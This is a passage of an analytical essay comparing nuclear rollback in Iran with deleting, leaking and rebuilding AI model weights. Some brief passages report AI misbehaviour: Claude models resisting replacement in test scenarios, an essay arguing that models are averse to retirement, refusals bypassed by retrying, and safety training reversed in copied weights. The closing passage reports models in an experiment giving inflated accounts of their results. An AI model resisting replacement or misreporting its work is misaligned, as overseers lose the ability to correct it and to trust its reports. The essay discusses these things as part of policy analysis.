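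Those images are good evidence about buildings. They cannot show what a small team could do with salvaged equipment in an ordinary workshop. But the American figure may also leave out something important, because a date does not reveal how likely the bomb is to work. Suppose a first attempt takes 12 months, each repair after a failure takes another 6, and every attempt has the same chance p of working. Then

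average time to a working bomb = 12 + 6 × (1 − p)/p months.

With skilled designers and p = 0.9, the average is just under 13 months. If the best designers are dead and p falls to 0.4, it rises to 21 months. An analyst asked only for the earliest possible date would give 12 months in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show how the killings could matter a good deal without changing the official timeline. Albright made a similar point to the Miami Herald's source, saying that the deaths had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

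### Whether know-how can be bombed

Grossi thinks a country can't unlearn what it has learned. A commentator quoted in *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, argued that wrecking sites and killing scientists would not be enough to destroy the knowledge behind Iran's programme, because the programme is decades old and home-grown. The Arms Control Association, which favours negotiated limits, also expects Iran to still have its expertise, and probably the key materials, after the war.

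The Institute responds that knowledge can be forgotten, lost or suppressed, and that future weapon-builders in Iran will have less information and experience and face more danger. The CSIS satellite study likewise states that the loss of tacit knowledge could lengthen the time Iran needs both to enrich uranium and to build a weapon.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Grossi was talking mainly about centrifuges, which depend on metalworking and industrial skills that many Iranians have, while the Institute was talking mainly about the weapon, which a small group had worked on in secret. Grossi has the better case on centrifuges, because hardly any of the eleven senior victims worked on them and the CSIS study gives no evidence that many skilled operators died. The Institute's argument about the weapon is plausible, though nobody outside Iran can measure the loss.

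Iranian officials say the dead can be replaced. Mohammad Eslami, who runs the country's atomic agency, told Frontline that the killings had had "zero impact" because the victims were university lecturers who didn't work for his organisation. That doesn't settle much, because SPND handled weapons work, not the atomic agency. Abbasi-Davani had also once run the agency, and the Institute describes another victim, Amir Hossein Feghhi, as the agency's deputy head. On 5 December 2026 Eslami told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti that the dead professors' students were outstanding engineers now working for the country. After the June war, however, the president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill.

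Fear may be damaging Iran's nuclear expertise as much as the killings. During the June war Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Al Majalla reports that Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who taught. Isolation protects the experts but separates them from students and laboratories, so they may pass on less of what they know.

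The same pressure could send knowledge across borders. According to Al Majalla, scientists connected with SPND secretly visited Russian military research institutions at least twice in 2024, looking for laser technology that would help them study implosion without a nuclear test. The Arms Control Association warns that if the Iranian state collapsed, its scientists might sell what they know, as Western governments feared Russian scientists would in the 1990s.

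### Unable or unwilling

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had not identified any work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). Supporters could take this as proof that the strikes worked.

The IAEA can judge the damaged sites only from a distance. Its inspectors have not entered any of them since the June war, and Grossi told the agency's board in September that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*). Since the war, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to AP's *Iran tells UN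 nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

In November the IAEA told member states it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors never saw. It doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

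The agency also has been unable to verify the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The Institute thinks between 265 and 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. Even if the highest figures are right, about 74 kilograms, more than enough for one bomb, would be somewhere else or destroyed.

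The lack of repairs has at least three possible explanations, and it doesn't help much in choosing between them because each would leave the sites unrepaired. Iran may have lost the people and equipment it would need. Its leaders may have decided to wait, since repair work at Natanz would invite another attack and the money is needed elsewhere. Or they may be rebuilding somewhere that nobody is watching, which would give them good reason to leave the old sites in ruins.

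The researcher Decker Eveleth told Frontline that, before the next war began, Iran had rebuilt essentially all the missile factories that Israel hit in June 2025, although he couldn't tell whether they had new machines inside. A country that can do that within about eight months has builders, money and working ministries. It therefore seems unlikely that Iran left its nuclear sites alone because it was unable to rebuild in general. The rebuilding doesn't show whether Iran still has people who could design a warhead.

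The wars may also have changed what Iran's leaders want. Shine said in July that the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons a necessity, though she wasn't certain that Iran would build them. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, thinks the strikes left Iran's motivation largely unchanged and that its leaders see the bomb as their best protection against another attack. If so, the campaign has made rebuilding take longer but has also given Iran more reason to start.

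With better access, inspectors could count the surviving centrifuges, weigh the uranium and find the missing plant, which would show how much of the delay is due to hardware. They would find it much harder to judge how much skill the weapon designers retain. Even in Iraq, where searchers could visit any site after the 2003 invasion, nobody tested the scientists' remaining skill.

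## Copies of trained AI models

A trained AI model's ability is much easier to check than a weapon designer's skill, because it lies in the weights and doesn't depend on what its makers remember. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model and see what it does.

A weapon design is a set of instructions, and Libya lacked the skill to follow the one it bought. A file of weights is already the finished product, so the person who runs it doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. Weights can also be copied exactly, whereas one of the British groups that copied the TEA laser never found out why its apparently identical machine failed. A computer can calculate a short checksum from each file of weights, and if the checksums match, the files are the same and the models have the same abilities.

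Someone who has a copy of a model's weights still has to get the model running. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the most popular free programs for running such models can handle it. According to the report, it was unclear how easy this would be at first, because Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips. This is an ordinary engineering problem, and the first person to solve it can publish the solution for everyone else.

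### Copying and running a trillion weights

The largest models that anyone can download now have a trillion weights or more. If engineers store each weight in one byte, a trillion of them take up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. There are eight bits in a byte, so over a 10-gigabit link

copying time = (8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^10 bits per second) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Sending a one-terabyte copy over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the investor Tunguz lists at 2.8 trillion weights, would take 37 minutes to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If everyone who has a one-terabyte copy keeps sending it to new people, one at a time, over the faster link, the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes and passes 1,000 in a little over two hours.

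Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Mistral's Large 4, a trillion-weight model, uses only 49 billion of its weights for each token, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). But the selection changes from token to token, so the machine must be able to read any of the trillion weights quickly. At one byte per weight, it must read about 49 gigabytes for every token it writes. The table shows how fast the model could write if reading the weights were the only limit, using round figures for the reading speeds.

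| Where the weights are | Reading speed, gigabytes per second | Time per token | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast disk | 10 | 4.9 seconds | 57 days |
| Main memory of a large server | 500 | 0.1 seconds | 27 hours |
| Memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips | 64,000 | Under a thousandth of a second | 13 minutes |

Eight B200s fit in one server and have about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough for the weights and the text being processed. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Engineers can also store each weight in half a byte, which halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. An owner could therefore run a trillion-weight model on much cheaper equipment, but too slowly for most of the work that makes these models valuable.

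### Who would have to delete what

How hard it is to get rid of a model depends mostly on who has the weights.

| Who has the weights | Who would have to delete them | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | The developer and any cloud company that runs the model for it | Access logs, audits and sworn statements, which can't rule out a hidden copy |
| Someone who stole or leaked them | The thief and everyone who received a copy | Investigators can search public websites but not private disks |
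| Anyone, because the developer published them | Everyone who ever downloaded them | Nobody could |

### Switching off a closed model

Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can cut off every customer at once. In mid-June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it was disabling both models for every customer because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. The company understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

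According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), customers had both models back by the end of the month. The government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on its security concerns. Nothing had to be rebuilt because the weights had existed throughout, so the delay was political. Among the disarmament steps that Mayhew and colleagues timed, the closest equivalent is taking warheads off missiles, which adds little to the rebuild time.

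Developers also withdraw old models for commercial reasons, which again is different from deleting them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5 but brought it back after some paying customers said they needed more time. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it available, for the time being, to companies that build on OpenAI's models.

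A developer might retire a model but still keep it because storage needs only disk space, while running the model needs working hardware. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models publicly available therefore grows roughly in line with their number. To avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of any it used heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

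Anthropic gave several reasons for the promise. Some users prefer an old model to its replacement, and researchers want to compare models from different years. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company's most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went further than anything other AI companies had done.

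Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for other models, though it says in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make other past models available again. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that withdrawing them is disrespectful.

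These are all arguments for keeping the weights. A government that wanted a dangerous model deleted would be asking Anthropic to break a public promise. That promise covers only the lifetime of the company. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell its old weights.

### Orders to delete

Regulators have already made companies destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement requiring Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children through a diet app. In a 2023 settlement over facial recognition, the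 pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete images from its system and any algorithms they had developed with those images.

No copy of these models is publicly known to have survived, although few people would have had a reason to keep one. The sworn statement helps because the regulator only has to make hiding a copy too risky to be worthwhile, rather than find every copy itself. This is possible when the owner is a known company whose managers could go to prison.

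Everalbum's case also shows that a deletion order may leave most of a company's capability intact. The company had closed the photo app and renamed itself Paravision before the settlement. It said it had already released a newer facial recognition model that used none of the app's photos. It had to delete the old models, but it could still do the same kind of work because it knew how to train new ones.

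Deleting a current language model would be a bigger job, even for an honest developer. It would have to find the main file, backups, copies on many servers, compressed versions, and checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). The developer's researchers may also have made their own modified versions. The Swiss government overlooked 39 folders of the Tinner files in a building it controlled, and a disk that holds a terabyte is smaller than one folder of paper. Still, a developer could make a fairly convincing case that it had found every copy if it had always restricted and recorded access to its weights, but not if it began keeping records only when the deletion order arrived.

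### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted them for anyone to download through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop's disk.

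Meta sent legal notices to websites that hosted copies or helped people download them. This could get particular pages taken down, but it couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Within about ten days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most businesses to use them, after which there was little point in pursuing the leaked copies.

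Developers find out about public leaks, but a government or criminal group that stole weights secretly would want to hide the theft, and copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer might see from its logs that the file had been copied out of its systems, but not how many times the thief had copied it since. Websites can check uploads against the checksum of a stolen file, but a thief can avoid this check by changing a single weight, which alters the checksum and has practically no effect on what the model can do.

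Developers can make a large model file harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that store it. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk.

A thief who took only a model's weights would not get any protections that the developer runs as separate programs, so the stolen copy would be less restricted than the product customers use. Bove describes Fable 5 as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, with more guardrails and safety filters added for general use. If those filters run separately, a copy of Fable 5's weights would lack them.

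### Published weights

A developer has little time to withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then removed them about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and reposted them elsewhere, which the original licence allowed. Commercial services continued to offer the model to their customers.

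Mistral was more careful with Large 4. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 but withheld the weights. Franzen reports that the company planned about three weeks of testing with software developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. They were on the website Hugging Face by 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Once the weights were public, Mistral could no longer withdraw the model from everyone.

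*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, states that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, block particular users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

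Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests in its tests, the highest rate it measured for any open model. This figure measures how the model behaves when nobody has tampered with it. In tests of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI got past the occasional refusals by retrying the same task a few times.

People can keep using a published model after its developer retires it. Mistral (2025) marks its open-weight model Large 3 as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and tells customers to use Large 4 for new projects, but anyone who downloaded Large 3 can run it for as long as they like. This is a major attraction for businesses that depend on a particular model, and AISI counts it among the benefits of open weights.

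Most of the industry wants to keep publishing model weights. Twenty-five companies signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, noted that Anthropic was the only major AI developer that hadn't signed. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the government's order in June would have affected only Anthropic's service, and people with copies could have kept using the model.

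### How far open models trail closed ones

Deleting a closed model achieves less if an equally capable open one already exists or soon will. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking a new open model and finding when a closed model first performed as well. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. AISI focused on the skills needed to attack computer systems.

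AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a longer test, models attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

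The table puts these results beside others, including several from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

| What the tests measured | When | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber attack skills | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
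| Cyber attack skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber attack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

It isn't clear from these figures whether the gap is closing. It appears to have narrowed for cyber skills in AISI's measurements and widened slightly for general ability in Epoch AI's index, but the two groups use different tests. The figures do support a lag of between three and ten months over the past two years.

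Well-known tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its competitors. On DeepSWE, a common programming test, Ergo scored 74.2 and Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's own tasks, which it had kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. One likely explanation is that developers prepare their models for the kind of problem in the common tests. The gap also depends heavily on the subject. On a set of scientific tasks, Ergo scored 21.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9.

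The lag puts a rough limit on what a government gains by having a single closed model deleted:

months gained = lag − age of the model when the developer deletes it.

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, deleting a model three months after its release keeps that level of ability out of general circulation for another 1 to 4 months. Deleting it after eight months gains nothing. The delay might be longer if the deletion also slowed developers of open models, some of whom train their models partly on the output of closed ones. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. A few months could still be useful, because network defenders would have time to fix weaknesses that an equally capable open model would find.

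### What an old copy is worth

A forbidden copy of a model may soon lose most of its value. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a closed model, in April 2026. By December, Ergo, which could be downloaded legally and for free, was beating it on Amazon's own tasks by 65.4 to 55.3. This is a good reason not to spend much effort hunting for the last copies of an outdated model.

However, as long as the file is intact, the old model is just as capable as it was on the day it was copied. By contrast, a weapon designer's skill fades without practice, and the tritium in a warhead decays. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Those attacks stop working once people update their browsers, but anyone with the weights can try the same thing with the next set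 of fixes.

The argument that old weights lose their value also assumes that developers keep producing better ones. A serious rollback would stop or at least slow that work. If governments deleted the best models and prevented anyone from training replacements, a surviving copy would become more valuable because it might be the most capable AI model in the world. The agreements that most depend on finding hidden copies would therefore give people the strongest incentive to hide them.

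Weights do nothing without hardware, however many copies exist. Ritchie would call a stored terabyte of them a dormant element. Better methods won't make that file much easier to run, because a trillion weights still have to fit in memory, but they do let developers put the same ability into a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. At present, the owner of a hidden copy could rent a suitable server by the hour and have the model working within a day or so. If nobody would rent or sell the owner any chips, rebuilding would take as long as it took to get some.

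## Rebuilding a deleted AI model from methods, data and people

If every copy of a model were gone, including backups, checkpoints and stolen copies, anyone who wanted an equally capable one would have to train it from scratch. How long that takes depends on which ingredients they still have.

| What retraining needs | Where it would probably survive | What a rebuilder could do without it |
|---|---|---|
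| Published methods | Papers and public code in every country | Nobody is likely to lose these |
| Unpublished methods | The developer's files and staff, and former staff at rival companies | Use public methods and more compute, or rediscover the secret ones |
| Data | Public collections, and the developer's private store | Collect web pages again and pay people to write and grade examples |
| Code | The developer's systems, and free software | Write it again, probably with AI help |
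| Skilled staff | The developer and its rivals | Train new people, who will waste some training runs |
| Compute | Data centres | Wait for chips, or for methods that need fewer of them |

Deleting the weights leaves everything in this table intact. A developer that kept its code, data, staff and chips would only have to repeat the training, which takes weeks or months for a large model. An outsider would have much less of this to start with.

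### How outsiders rebuilt GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published the weights of a much smaller version and a paper on the method. Outsiders who wanted the full model were in much the same position as someone rebuilding a deleted one.

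Six months later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version. OpenAI had kept its training text private but described it as web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up. Gokaslan and Cohen collected similar pages, adapted another research group's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their model did about as well as OpenAI's on several standard tests. OpenAI released the full weights that November.

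None of the people Collins interviewed had built the TEA laser from written sources alone. Gokaslan and Cohen had an easier job, partly because working code leaves out much less than a circuit diagram does. They could also compare their results with the smaller versions that OpenAI had released.

Rebuilding GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000. In January 2026 he trained a model of the same standard for about $73, in three hours on one rented server with eight chips. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

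Cheaper chips account for part of this fall, and better data and methods account for the rest. Patel and Han (2026) compared data with methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Anyone rebuilding GPT-2 today therefore benefits mainly from text that others have already collected and filtered. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from poorer text.

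### How much a rebuilder saves by waiting

GPT-2 was small even by the standards of 2020. For the largest models compute is the main expense, and a rebuilder who is short of it can wait for algorithmic efficiency to improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. If that continues,

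operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ 6^t.

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, a 36-fold reduction. On 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training would take 8 days instead of 289.

The saving in money would be similar. In a message that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If the figure was $30 million, a sixfold annual improvement would bring it below $1 million by February 2027, even if chip prices did not change. Developers also pay for staff and for many experiments before training, and a rebuilder who had lost the results of those experiments would have to pay for some of them again.

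To get the sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 sets of tests. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was about 0.168. A year's improvement in method was therefore worth as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), which is about 6.

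The weak point is the estimate of k, which Ho and colleagues based on only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Depending on the family, the annual saving ranged from a factor of 1, meaning no improvement, to a factor of 50.

Other studies give lower rates. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a well-known image recognition system fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The two savings that Patel and Han measured also multiply to about 44, over six years. In a 2024 study of language models, another team that included Ho found a rate of 2.8 times a year. The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today and assumes the same 10,000 chips.

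| What the estimate covers | Annual saving | Operations needed after two years | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 3.4 × 10^25 | 98 days |
| Small language models with public methods and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 82 days |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36 days |
| Leading models, central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days |
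| Leading models, top of their range | 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 3 hours |

The sixfold figure could be too low for a rebuilder, who only has to match a model that already existed. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the cost of catching up with an existing level of ability falls much faster than sixfold, although a commenter thought the estimate was too high for several reasons. Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting a fixed set of computer code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of this speedup, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency.

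These savings weaken any agreement that limits compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to catch someone training to the same level of ability. Suppose an agreement covered only training runs above 10^25 operations. With the compute required falling sixfold a year, a developer could rebuild the 10^26 model below that threshold after about 15 months.

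Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better training methods wouldn't loosen such a limit. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out the next stage, in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. Someone rebuilding a model could stay within the limit and put more effort into that stage.

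### Would methods keep improving during a halt?

The sixfold rate can't continue for long. After ten years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.7 × 10^18, which is less than Patel and Han used for some of their experiments. One server with eight chips would complete the training in about nine minutes.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that many better methods help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets implied that it would need about 350 times less. They attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on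 a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

The best methods save less compute in a small run than in a large one, so they would help a rebuilder with few chips less. Methods may also be harder to discover without large runs, since a valuable idea can look useless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, they extrapolate far beyond their experiments. The largest model they trained had 29 million weights, less than a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and they didn't study any method introduced after 2023.

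Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that new methods can save more compute at larger scales, but expects the effect to be small if compute merely stops growing. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Matching it with the previous year's methods would have taken 10^26, so the apparent saving is 3.3 times. If the company had tried the new methods with the previous year's budget of 10^25, the saving would have been 2.5 times, so most of the progress would remain without any growth in compute. This argument is reasonable for a freeze, but a rollback that removed most chips would force researchers to work at much smaller scales, where the loss could be far greater.

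Experience at Anthropic partly supports both arguments. According to Kaplan, better methods have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A limit on the size of a single training run would evidently have allowed a lot of progress. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. A halt that also restricted those experiments would slow the search for better methods.

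Some valuable ideas come from small experiments. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024 a contestant introduced a training method called Muon, which cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The Chinese company Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, but first had to correct an instability that appeared only in larger runs. An enthusiast could have found Muon during a halt, but could not have discovered or fixed the instability.

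*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods that also work in small runs reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5, and concluded that export controls on chips could slow AI progress but not fully prevent it. The same is probably true of a halt. If the annual reduction fell from sixfold to twofold, a hundredfold reduction would take 6.6 years instead of 2.6. Progress might be faster at first, while researchers published or combined ideas they already had when the halt began.

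### Secret methods and unwritten skill

AI companies have valuable methods that they don't publish. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

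If a few sentences in a report could help a competitor, the knowledge in them is secret but not tacit, because somebody has written it down or easily could. It survives as long as the developer keeps its files, so an order to delete only the weights would not remove it.

Training a large model also takes practical skill. Patel and Han explain that as models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Even small runs are sensitive to their settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to enlarge a Transformer with one common training method once they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Another team found settings that made that method work nearly as well as its main alternative. A researcher therefore can't tell from a failed run whether the method is bad or the settings are wrong.

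But engineers can write down much of this experience. Meta published the logbook from its training of a model with 175 billion weights on 992 chips. Over about two months in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When training became unstable, they resumed from an earlier checkpoint with smaller adjustments to the weights. Anyone can read this logbook, whereas a weapons laboratory would classify any such record it kept.

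Developers also build their skill into tools. Alex Paino, who helped lead the training of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, estimated in April 2025 that five to ten people could retrain a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch. OpenAI had credited hundreds of people with the original. Paino assumed the small team would have everything OpenAI had learned and built since, so the estimate applies to a developer that has lost only its weights. A team without those tools would need more people and would have to solve some of the old problems again.

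Competition for staff suggests that companies still place a high value on what people know. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed that description. Such offers don't show that the skill is tacit, because a new employee may also bring secrets or be good at having ideas. But employees who change companies take knowledge with them, so if one developer had to delete its models, files and code, former employees elsewhere could still describe much of what it had done.

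A rebuilder can avoid some of the work through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. In March 2023 a Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then used them to train the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models. In a brief comparison, the new model behaved much like OpenAI's. The project cost less than $600, but it relied on models that Meta and OpenAI had already spent far more to develop. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their calculation because the compute used in the final training run would not reflect everything that went into them.

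Distillation works only while a capable teacher exists. If a government had one model deleted, a rebuilder could learn from a competing model. If governments had all the strongest models deleted, a rebuilder could no longer learn from them directly, but customers would still have their saved conversations with those models, and researchers have published large collections of model answers.

### AI systems as carriers of know-how

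AI systems now do a large part of the technical work of building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as reported in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026). Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running well-specified experiments but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

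Someone with a deleted model's original code and data would probably get a lot of help from an AI system in rebuilding it. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to an Anthropic passage reposted by the Chinese site 53AI, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

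AI models do much worse when they have to find the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Human researchers had recently published a training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a technique as good as that one. Neither had seen the researchers' paper or could use the internet.

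Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, while Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Sol reached 35% on a more generous count, but its technique made training much slower. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Their reports also made the results look more original and successful than they were, so a person would have to check all of their work.

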